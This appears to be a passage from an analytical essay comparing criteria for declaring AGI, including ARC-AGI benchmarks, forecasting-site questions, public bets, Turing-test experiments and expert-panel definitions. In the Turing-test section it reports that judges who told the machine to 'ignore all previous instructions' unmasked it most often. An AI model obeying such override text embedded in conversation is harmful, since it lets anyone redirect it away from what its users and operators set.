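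Chollet's criterion is close to the second stage of Legg's test for minimal AGI, in which a team looks for ordinary tasks that the system fails, except that it has no time limit, whereas Legg would stop after a month or two. Its advantage is that developers can't prepare for tasks that nobody has written yet. As with Legg's test, how convincing a failed search is depends on who searched, so a standing cash prize for anyone who finds an ordinary task that the system fails would help.

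"Easy" also needs a threshold. A game was eligible for ARC-AGI-3 if at least two of its ten testers finished it. If the rule had required nine, some games would have been ineligible, and the designers might run out of suitable tasks sooner.

How long each benchmark lasts is a rough measure of how hard it has become to find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% on the adapted harness in six months. Companies now put far more money and effort into these tests, which explains some of the acceleration, but new tasks of this kind seem to stay hard for AI for less and less time.

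Tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI had not run out by December 2026. For example, most adults can recognize someone they met two days ago, while long-term memory still looked like a weakness of the leading models. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Most people find inventing things difficult, so it is unclear whether such tasks can still be easy for humans. If they are not, ARC-AGI-4 could be a good benchmark but provide little evidence about whether AI has met Chollet's criterion.

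The criterion may be too strict. A machine might be able to learn nearly any job and still have a few odd blind spots, much as people fall for optical illusions. It would not count as AGI as long as someone could build a puzzle around one of those blind spots.

In another way, the criterion is too weak for ARC Prize's own definition, under which AGI can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. People can learn surgery and the violin, but neither is easy, so a system could do every task people find easy and still be unable to learn either.

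### Why ARC Prize does not count a perfect score as AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and the AGI Society repeats this caution in its comparison of tests. ARC Prize kept to this position after Astra scored 99.9%, a result it called meaningful progress towards generalization. Unlike most real work, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The median human attempt took only 7.4 minutes, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a system could learn a job over several months.

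Failure on ARC-AGI-3 is more informative than success. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a lowest common denominator of what real tasks demand, such as planning and adapting to something new. A system that can't meet these demands in a simple game will probably struggle with them elsewhere, but one that can may still lack other abilities that general intelligence requires.

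In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built explicit models of the games, but considered it unknown how robust this ability was. He expected it to do best in fields where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation had similarly argued in March that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and they get exact feedback, while human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities at work in the mathematical proofs of 2026 as in the games. The proofs do not settle the matter, however, because a computer can check answers in mathematics too.

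ARC Prize says it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version of an AI improves itself further. Under its definition of AGI, testers would also need to see a system learn skills that take people months to learn, in fields where answers can't be checked automatically, and at a cost closer to a person's.

Interpreting a score also requires knowing how much preparation went into it. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes during a game but not the practice it had beforehand. The foundation keeps its test games private and makes them unlike the public ones. This prevents direct memorization, but developers could still train a system on large numbers of invented games in the same style, a danger the foundation warned of before any model had done well. One check would be to give an existing model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, a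 new kind of test on the day the test is released, without changing the model. If the model learned the new tasks as efficiently as people do, practice on similar games would be a much less likely explanation for its score on the old ones.

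## Task lists fixed in advance by forecasters and bettors

Forecasters and bettors must write resolution criteria, the conditions that will settle a question or bet, years before anyone knows what AI will be good at. ARC Prize can replace its benchmark when AI does well on it, but forecasters and bettors can't replace their criteria because the people who bet against them would object. The best-known criteria for AGI come from two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and two bets, made in 2002 and 2024.

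### One Atari game short of "weakly general" AI

The easier of the two Metaculus questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). To settle it, one AI system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a demanding version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy)
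- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the 1980s game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tasks as done, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT.

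This count is a little generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande, a harder version of the Winograd test, though this hardly matters now because later models do better. The SAT condition is a bigger problem. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, well above the 600 needed for the 75th percentile in 2016, but a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't check this, and a strict judge could disqualify every leading model because of it.

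The three successes also came from three different models, but the question requires a single system so that nobody can meet its criteria by combining specialized ones. This requirement probably won't matter here, because any leading model of late 2026 should be able to do what GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 did.

Montezuma's Revenge was notorious among AI researchers because a player has to avoid traps and fetch keys for a long time before scoring, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from. Uber's program Go-Explore beat the game in 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of practice. In a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), forecasters expected that by the end of April 2026 an AI would learn the game in under half an hour. This does not seem to have happened, and no leading general-purpose model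 has made a well-known attempt at even the easier 100-hour version.

GPT-6 Astra could probably work out the rules of Montezuma's Revenge, judging by its performance on ARC-AGI-3. But the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. The condition has also become a weaker test, because models have been trained on complete walkthroughs of the game, and a system that explored all 24 rooms today might be following a memorized map.

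### A Ferrari kit and 57 exams

The harder question refers to "general AI", without "weakly". Its full criteria appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, Manifold. This question also has four conditions, but only "at least some humans" must be able to meet them.

The first is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio files, and judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. No published experiment with adversarial judges comes close to this length. Audio may also make the test harder to pass. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested live speech systems, human judges classified 73% of the recorded dialogues correctly, so they could often still recognize a machine by its voice. The Metaculus test is easier in this respect because a system could prepare an audio clip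 before sending it.

For the robotics condition, a system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Developers may give it whatever robot hands it needs. No one seems to have demonstrated this publicly. In 2018, engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore got two robot arms to do a simpler task, assembling the frame of an IKEA chair, in about 20 minutes, but the engineers had worked out the order of the steps themselves. Under the Metaculus condition, the machine must work out the order itself and handle many small parts that are easy to drop or bend. Robots have improved a great deal since 2018, so the chair is better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what robots can do now.

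The third condition concerns a multiple-choice dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, with questions from 57 subjects such as law, virology and abstract algebra. The system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. Leading models reached the 90% average in 2024. The 75% minimum is harder to judge because some of the official answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues checked part of the dataset in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If enough official answers are wrong, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score below 75%, and a system could pass only by learning the mistakes. It is also doubtful that any single human could pass, as with MIRI's set of vocational exams.

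Finally, the system must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 programming benchmark, with its first answer to each. A current model might well pass, but recent scores are hard to find because AI companies moved on to harder tests years ago.

| Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | |
| Loebner-type Turing test | Probably met |
| Winograd-type test | Probably met |
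| SAT mathematics | Score met, limit on training data unverified |
| Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours | Apparently untested |
| **General AI** | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Untested |
| Assembly of a model car | Unmet, with no known demonstration |
| 57 subjects | Average met, minimum in every subject unconfirmed |
| APPS problems | Untested on current models, as far as is known |

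General AI also requires one system to meet all four conditions. To show that it is unified, the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question and report on its progress while it builds the car. A language model would fail if it handed the kit to a separate robot program it knew nothing about, but it should pass if it directed the robot itself and could say which screw it was looking for.

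There are three ways to resolve the question, and the earliest one counts:

1. Someone demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions.
2. The developers of an existing system state confidently and credibly that it could meet them.
3. The question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

Under the second route, a company could settle the question without testing its system on a Ferrari kit. It would have to claim these four abilities in particular, because a general claim to have AGI is not enough. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, but Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still collecting forecasts in early December. The official date of general AI would be the day the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the ruling came later. A committee that met in 2028 could therefore decide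 that general AI had arrived in 2027.

The weaker question was also open when Metaculus showed a forecast for it in July 2026. The estimates have moved in an odd way.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 |

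Between October 2025 and July 2026, the estimate for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier. The estimate for weakly general AI moved only six weeks earlier, after slipping to mid-2028 in the June copy of Metaculus. It would be strange for the easier milestone's estimate to change so little during a year of such rapid progress if the forecasts measured only how capable AI will be. Forecasters are likely also guessing when someone will test a leading model on an Atari game and whether the judges will accept the SAT result.

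### What Turing-test experiments have shown

Three of the four lists discussed here include or consist of a Turing test. In the imitation game Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark of fooling 30% of judges within five minutes comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion. He left the length of the test and the choice of judges open.

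*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the result behind Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5. Students and paid online workers chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. They picked GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time. In a 15-minute version that used GPT-5 instead, the figure was 59%. The judges were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time in the short version and 17% in the long one.

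GPT-4.5 achieved this result only after Jones and Bergen told it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When told only to convince the judge that it was human, it won 36% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, which is fair, but the gap shows that GPT-4.5, unlike the people in the experiment, had to be told how to seem human.

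The judges weren't very adversarial either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were right most often. A panel given two hours and told to expose the machine would presumably try both.

In Finland in May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran what appears to be the latest experiment with live judges (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the machine to fail because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They gave the model, ChatGPT 5.2, the same description of the experiment as the human players and let it write its own instructions rather than writing a persona for it. They added only a rule that its answers be about as long as the person's.

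Each of the 36 participants was a judge in one game and a respondent in another. The judge typed a question, saw a human answer and a machine answer side by side, and chose the one they thought was human. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Of the 36 verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three counted as undecided because the judge had no confidence in them. Segersven and Henttonen had registered beforehand that the machine would pass if the judges did no better than chance, and it passed.

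That rule is easier to satisfy in a small experiment. Segersven and Henttonen subtract wrong verdicts from right ones and divide by the total, which gives 0.03. With 36 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. The top of that range corresponds to judges who are right about two times out of three, so the experiment could have missed a real ability to spot the machine. Jones and Bergen's result for GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem, because judges picked the machine as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

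The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language. Many took slang and a missing comma as signs of a human, and ChatGPT's answers contained both. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear. Judges with specialist knowledge may therefore be harder to fool than the judges in either experiment.

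In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, with 1,916 human judges and 72,191 short tests. The tests covered conversation and five other tasks, such as captioning pictures and predicting where people look. The researchers describe the gap between humans and AI as narrowing, which suggests that it hadn't closed on every task.

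It is unclear whether these results are evidence of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen think the test now measures how humanlike a system seems. In their experiment, ignorance was one of the most reliable signs of a human, so a machine has to withhold much of its knowledge to pass. Turing foresaw this for arithmetic and wrote that a machine should make deliberate mistakes, because a judge could otherwise identify it by its accuracy. An AGI that was far better than people at arithmetic and didn't hide it would quickly fail his test.

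### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records a stake of $20,000, which will go to the winner's chosen charity.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) fills in the details of the test, most of which Turing had left out. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on the committee or appoint someone in their place, and those two members choose the third. Each judge interviews the computer and every foil by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The foils and the computer may invent a life story.

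To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 or 15 minutes | 30 to 100 minutes, typically five questions | Two hours per candidate |
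| Judges | Students and paid online workers | Volunteers from a university's database | Three people the committee selects |
| Candidates | One person, one machine | One person, one machine | Three people, one machine |
| To pass | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance | Two of three judges fooled, and a high enough rank |

The published experiments therefore don't settle the bet, and they provide little evidence about how it will go. A model that can imitate a person for eight messages may contradict itself in the second hour, or reveal that it is a machine by never getting tired or annoyed. But the Finnish games show that careful questions don't necessarily expose a machine. A forecast in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% for Kurzweil in August 2025, after Jones and Bergen released a first version of their study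 but before the Finnish experiment.

The rules require at least three trials in a session, each with its own interviews and votes, but they don't say how many the computer has to pass. The number matters because even a computer that the judges ranked exactly as they rank people would have only a somewhat better than even chance of ranking high enough in any one trial. If that chance were 60%, the computer would pass at least one of three trials 94% of the time, but all three only 22% of the time. The committee can set the number in its detailed procedures, and it would be wise to do so before it knows the votes.

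### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, so he will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if Brundage wins. They left out physical tasks such as cooking because they didn't want the bet to depend on robot hardware.

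| Task | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters | GPT-5 was weak on long videos in 2025. No judged trial known |
| 2. Do the same for new novels, including what is between the lines | Probably feasible. GPT-5 had full marks for reading long documents |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Drafting is easy, but reliability is unproven |
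| 4. Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong but partial: ARC-AGI-3 |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No judged trial known |
| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language | AI writes programs of this length, but nobody has shown that they have no bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | No known example |
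| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No known example |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Open to argument after the proofs of 2026 |
| 10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Far advanced, but the agreed trial hasn't happened |

For tasks 7, 8 and 9, the AI must work with little or no human involvement.

On the day of GPT-6 Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He had not had early access to the model, and he called his whole assessment of it very tentative.

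The bet doesn't require a demonstrated success, though he may be right that there hadn't been one. Marcus and Brundage agreed that their judges should ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, which they put at around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They didn't want a task to count as a failure just because no company expected to make money from it. The absence of an AI that writes obituaries on request is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do task 3.

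The verdict on task 4 looks the most doubtful, because Astra had learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games so efficiently. Marcus could answer that "almost any new video game" includes fast three-dimensional ones. That reading seems reasonable, though a judge might well disagree.

AI had also made a lot of progress in mathematics. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had taken three weeks to turn a proof of the strong prime number theorem into computer-checkable form. Human mathematicians had been working on this since early 2024 and supplied some of the plan Gauss followed. The bet now requires a perfect score on each of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

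Task 6 may be the hardest of the ten to judge, because testing can't prove that code has no bugs. Taken literally, it is also a task that almost no professional programmer could complete, since it requires 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

A reader who commented on the bet made a similar objection to tasks 7 to 9, arguing that hardly any people can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, so an AI that did would be well beyond AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage had themselves described four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans.

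The threshold of eight offsets this less than it seems to. If the judges are generous and pass tasks 1 to 6 and the mathematical proofs, Brundage has seven and still loses. He can't win without a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or a discovery of Nobel caliber. The discovery looks like his best chance, given the original mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026. But the judges would have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics is a "scientific" discovery, whether it shifts a paradigm, and how much the people involved contributed, none of which is about how general the system is.

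Marcus and Brundage's original use of the list has a good defense. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but didn't claim that an AI with fewer successes must lack it. The objection is much stronger when someone uses the list to reject a claim of AGI, as Marcus did in September 2026, because a system could match a competent professional at everything and never come close to winning a Pulitzer.

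Forecasters seem to have recognized early how much the last few tasks would matter. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, Marcus had an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 99% chance that before 2030 AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it, and a 90% chance that it would be able to convert proofs.

### Who can change the terms

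The main attraction of such lists is that neither side can quietly change the standard once results come in. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had reason to welcome the news, but as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts, the contest was not the test he and Kapor had agreed on, and he published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Because the rules were written down, he could predict this without seeming to make excuses, and Kapor can't dismiss a real pass later by asking for a harder test.

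The terms can still change, though. Marcus and Brundage have amended theirs to require that the biographies and obituaries match those in the New York Times in length and quality, which is an odd standard for what was presumably one of the four tasks for ordinary adults. They also made the mathematics easier by excluding proofs that rely on results not yet in any computer library. Kurzweil and Kapor may change their rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. These changes are much less worrying than a company privately revising its own definition of AGI, because the opponent has to agree to them and everyone can read the result.

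Criteria with fixed wording can become outdated. The Loebner Prize seems to have ended in 2019, so nobody can win its silver medal any more. APPS has gone out of use, and the limit on SAT exams in the training set assumes that someone can count them. Forecasters and bettors could hardly have foreseen all this, but loosening the terms now would undermine their credibility, which comes from having been fixed in advance.

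It would be easier to make sure that someone runs the tests. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules provide for a final session in 2029, whether or not any AI company is interested. Metaculus has no such arrangement, so its questions could stay open for years after a system can meet every condition. Resolving the weakly general question may now require only a few days of work by someone with a leading model and a copy of Montezuma's Revenge.

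## Matching top professionals in every occupation

Metaculus and the bettors let a handful of tasks stand for general ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that covers every desk job in the economy. The institute put it to its expert panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders and economists, and to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. To count as AGI under this definition, an AI system must:

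- be commercially available
- outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, going by how people performed in 2025
- do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor

### What each clause requires

The first condition rules out a system that a company keeps for its own use, however capable it is.

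The 90th percentile means that if testers ranked 1,000 tax accountants, the machine would have to beat the one in 100th place. The definition doesn't specify whether to rank people overall or task by task. Ranking them task by task sets a higher bar, because the accountant who comes 100th overall will rank well below that on some tasks. The machine would have to beat whoever comes 100th on each task, who would be a different person from one task to the next.

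Fixing the year at 2025 keeps the standard from rising as software improves. Genewein and colleagues tie their threshold for superintelligence to the technology of 2010 for the same reason. But many professionals already used chatbots in 2025, and it is unclear whether they may use them in the comparison.

"Mainly non-physical" clearly covers occupations such as law, programming and accounting. It also seems to cover priests, judges and diplomats, whose work is valuable partly because a person does it. A strict reader could deny that any machine outperforms a good priest at comforting the bereaved, and for that reason alone the criterion would not be met.

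The cost limit is generous. If a report takes an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, the machine may use $5,000 worth of computing to write a better one. Few employers would pay five times the price for slightly better work, so a system could meet the definition and replace hardly anyone. The limit also covers only the cost of running the model, not the wages of whoever supervises it and corrects its mistakes. Even so, GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded the limit on ARC-AGI-3, where it cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a person.

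For the purposes of the forecast, AGI exists when more than half of the panelists agree that it does. This is better than letting a developer decide, as OpenAI's contract once did, but the panelists don't have to see any particular test result. They could agree years after a system first met the criteria, or agree too early about a system that nobody had tested on actuarial work.

A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition: the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher human standard but allows the system to fail in a few occupations. A system could meet either version without meeting the other, so it is not entirely clear what the panelists were forecasting.

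### Why "every" is so demanding

Suppose there are 300 mainly non-physical occupations with 20 tasks each, and the machine may fail at most two tasks in each occupation. It can fail 600 of the 6,000 tasks and still be AGI, provided it fails two in each. But a machine that fails only three tasks isn't AGI if all three belong to the same occupation, such as actuary.

Now suppose the machine has a 99% chance of passing in each occupation, and that the results are independent. Its chance of passing in all of them is

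$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. On average it would fail in three occupations. To have an even chance of passing everywhere, it would need a 99.8% chance in each.

The number of occupations also depends on who draws up the list. The US government's standard classification has 867, including physical jobs, and treats lawyers as a single occupation. A tester who separated patent lawyers from divorce lawyers would make the test harder without changing the definition.

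People would do far worse than the machine. If one person in ten met the standard in each of ten independent fields, one in ten billion would meet it in all ten, or about one person in a world population of just over eight billion. For 300 fields, the chance would be one in 10^300.

People's abilities in different professions are not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimate too low or too high. Someone who is good at law is more likely than average to be good at accounting, which raises the number of people who might reach the bar in both. But someone who spends ten years becoming an excellent lawyer has less time to learn accounting, which lowers that number. The one-in-ten figure is also far too high, because the bar is the 90th percentile among professionals, and most people have never worked in a given profession.

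Assuming that results in different occupations are independent probably makes the test look harder for a machine than it is. Software can learn law without losing time for accounting, and many of its failures have a common cause. A system that forgets what happened last week would fail in hundreds of occupations, and fixing its memory could let it pass in all of them. If every failure had the same cause, a 99% chance of passing in each occupation would mean a 99% chance of passing in all 300.

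A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a flaw that ruins the system everywhere, and otherwise an independent 0.5% chance of failure in each occupation. The system still has a 99% chance of passing in any one occupation, but only a 22% chance of passing in all of them. Shared causes of failure raise the chance of passing everywhere, but a small number of failures specific to single occupations keeps it low. Such failures seem likely in small professions that publish little about how they work.

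### The forecasts of 2050 and 2047

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median year for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People who quote these dates often leave out the assumption. When it is taken into account, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

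The same experts expected AI to reach 80% reliability by 2030 on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The twenty-year gap between 2030 and 2050 suggests how much harder they think it is to cover every occupation at a higher standard and convince a majority of the panel.

There is good reason to think 2050 is too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts, including his own as a member of this panel, with what happened. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had underestimated it less. His own forecast for the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve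 a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These errors concern mathematics, programming and company revenue, and it isn't clear how far they apply to 300 occupations. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment by now, and Todd says they were right about that. Still, the errors about AI's abilities were all in the same direction.

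Forecasters give much earlier dates for criteria that cover fewer kinds of work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast covers only one occupation, so it could be right without contradicting the panel. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects forecasts for AI that can do "most" purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. Every forecaster in the collection who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

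### Other definitions that require expertise

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses a less strict definition. Its *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* defines AGI as AI that can take over the vast majority of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including on complex projects that last months. A system that was hopeless at a few small professions would still qualify. But METR's definition is stricter about long projects, because the panel's allows a system to fail one task in ten. In many occupations, that tenth could include running a whole project from start to finish, which is what employers pay senior people to do.

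Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. The system could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

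Amodei compares the machine with more exceptional people than the panel does, but in fewer fields. A system that made discoveries in biology but couldn't handle insurance claims might count as powerful AI, but it would fail the panel's test. A system at the 90th percentile in every occupation would pass that test, even if it never had an idea worth a Nobel Prize. Amodei's definition is more useful for someone who wants to know when AI could cure diseases, because finding cures doesn't require skill in unrelated work such as insurance.

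*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that used two other terms. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude cases in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The panel's published definition has no such exception, so it is hard to apply to priests.

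| Definition | Compared with | Coverage | Must pass in | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 90th-percentile professionals | Mainly non-physical occupations | Every occupation, on 90% of tasks in each | Up to five times the human cost |
| METR | Experts | Non-physical work, with months-long projects | The vast majority | No limit given |
| Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Mental work done through a computer | Most relevant fields | No limit given |
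| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | All tasks, including physical ones | Every task | Below the human cost |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers | All occupations, including physical ones | Every occupation | Below the human cost |

Like OpenAI's charter, the two survey terms use a plural ("machines"), so a collection of specialized machines could achieve full automation of labor without any general system. The panel's definition requires "a system", so it is the better test of generality, even though it leaves out physical work.

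### Two survey wordings, seventy years apart

Sarma and colleagues cited this survey's medians of 2047 and 2116 when they distinguished capability from deployment. The medians from three rounds of the survey show that the gap existed before 2023.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
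| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The survey told respondents in both cases to think about feasibility, not adoption. If they followed the instructions, the time that companies and regulators need to catch up can't explain the gap.

The gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap, but they mention several possibilities.

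The gap between tasks and occupations could be purely an effect of wording. Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw, for example, a 50% chance of a milestone, while the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set period, such as 20 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. The two questions are logically the same, yet the answers differed by 17 years, which is still only a quarter of the gap between tasks and occupations.

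Respondents may also see an occupation as more than its tasks. A person asked about "every task" might think of writing an essay or folding laundry, but when asked about surgeons might think of handling unexpected bleeding, dealing with a frightened family, and taking responsibility for a decision. These are also tasks, but lists of tasks seldom include them.

Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who answered the question about occupations could allow for wars and other catastrophes. This must have made their forecasts somewhat later, but it seems unlikely to explain the seventy-year gap, since they would have had to consider a lasting disruption very probable.

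The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The date of full automation depends entirely on the last occupation, which they had just been thinking about. Respondents who got the question about tasks had no such prompt, and may have pictured a typical hard task instead of the hardest one.

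Part of the gap could come from the statistical analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning such answers into one curve requires judgment, both in fitting a distribution to each person's answers and in combining the distributions. Respondents who got fixed dates usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The median for full automation was 93 years ahead, so for many of them it had to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. The gap is much smaller for early dates, which fall within the range of the questions. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

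A new survey could separate some of these explanations by asking a random half of the respondents to name the last task that machines will master before they give a date for "every task". If their dates were decades later than the other half's, the prompt would explain much of the gap. The result would also matter for the 2026 panel, because "every occupation" can also lead panelists to look for the hardest case, and those who looked harder may have given later dates.

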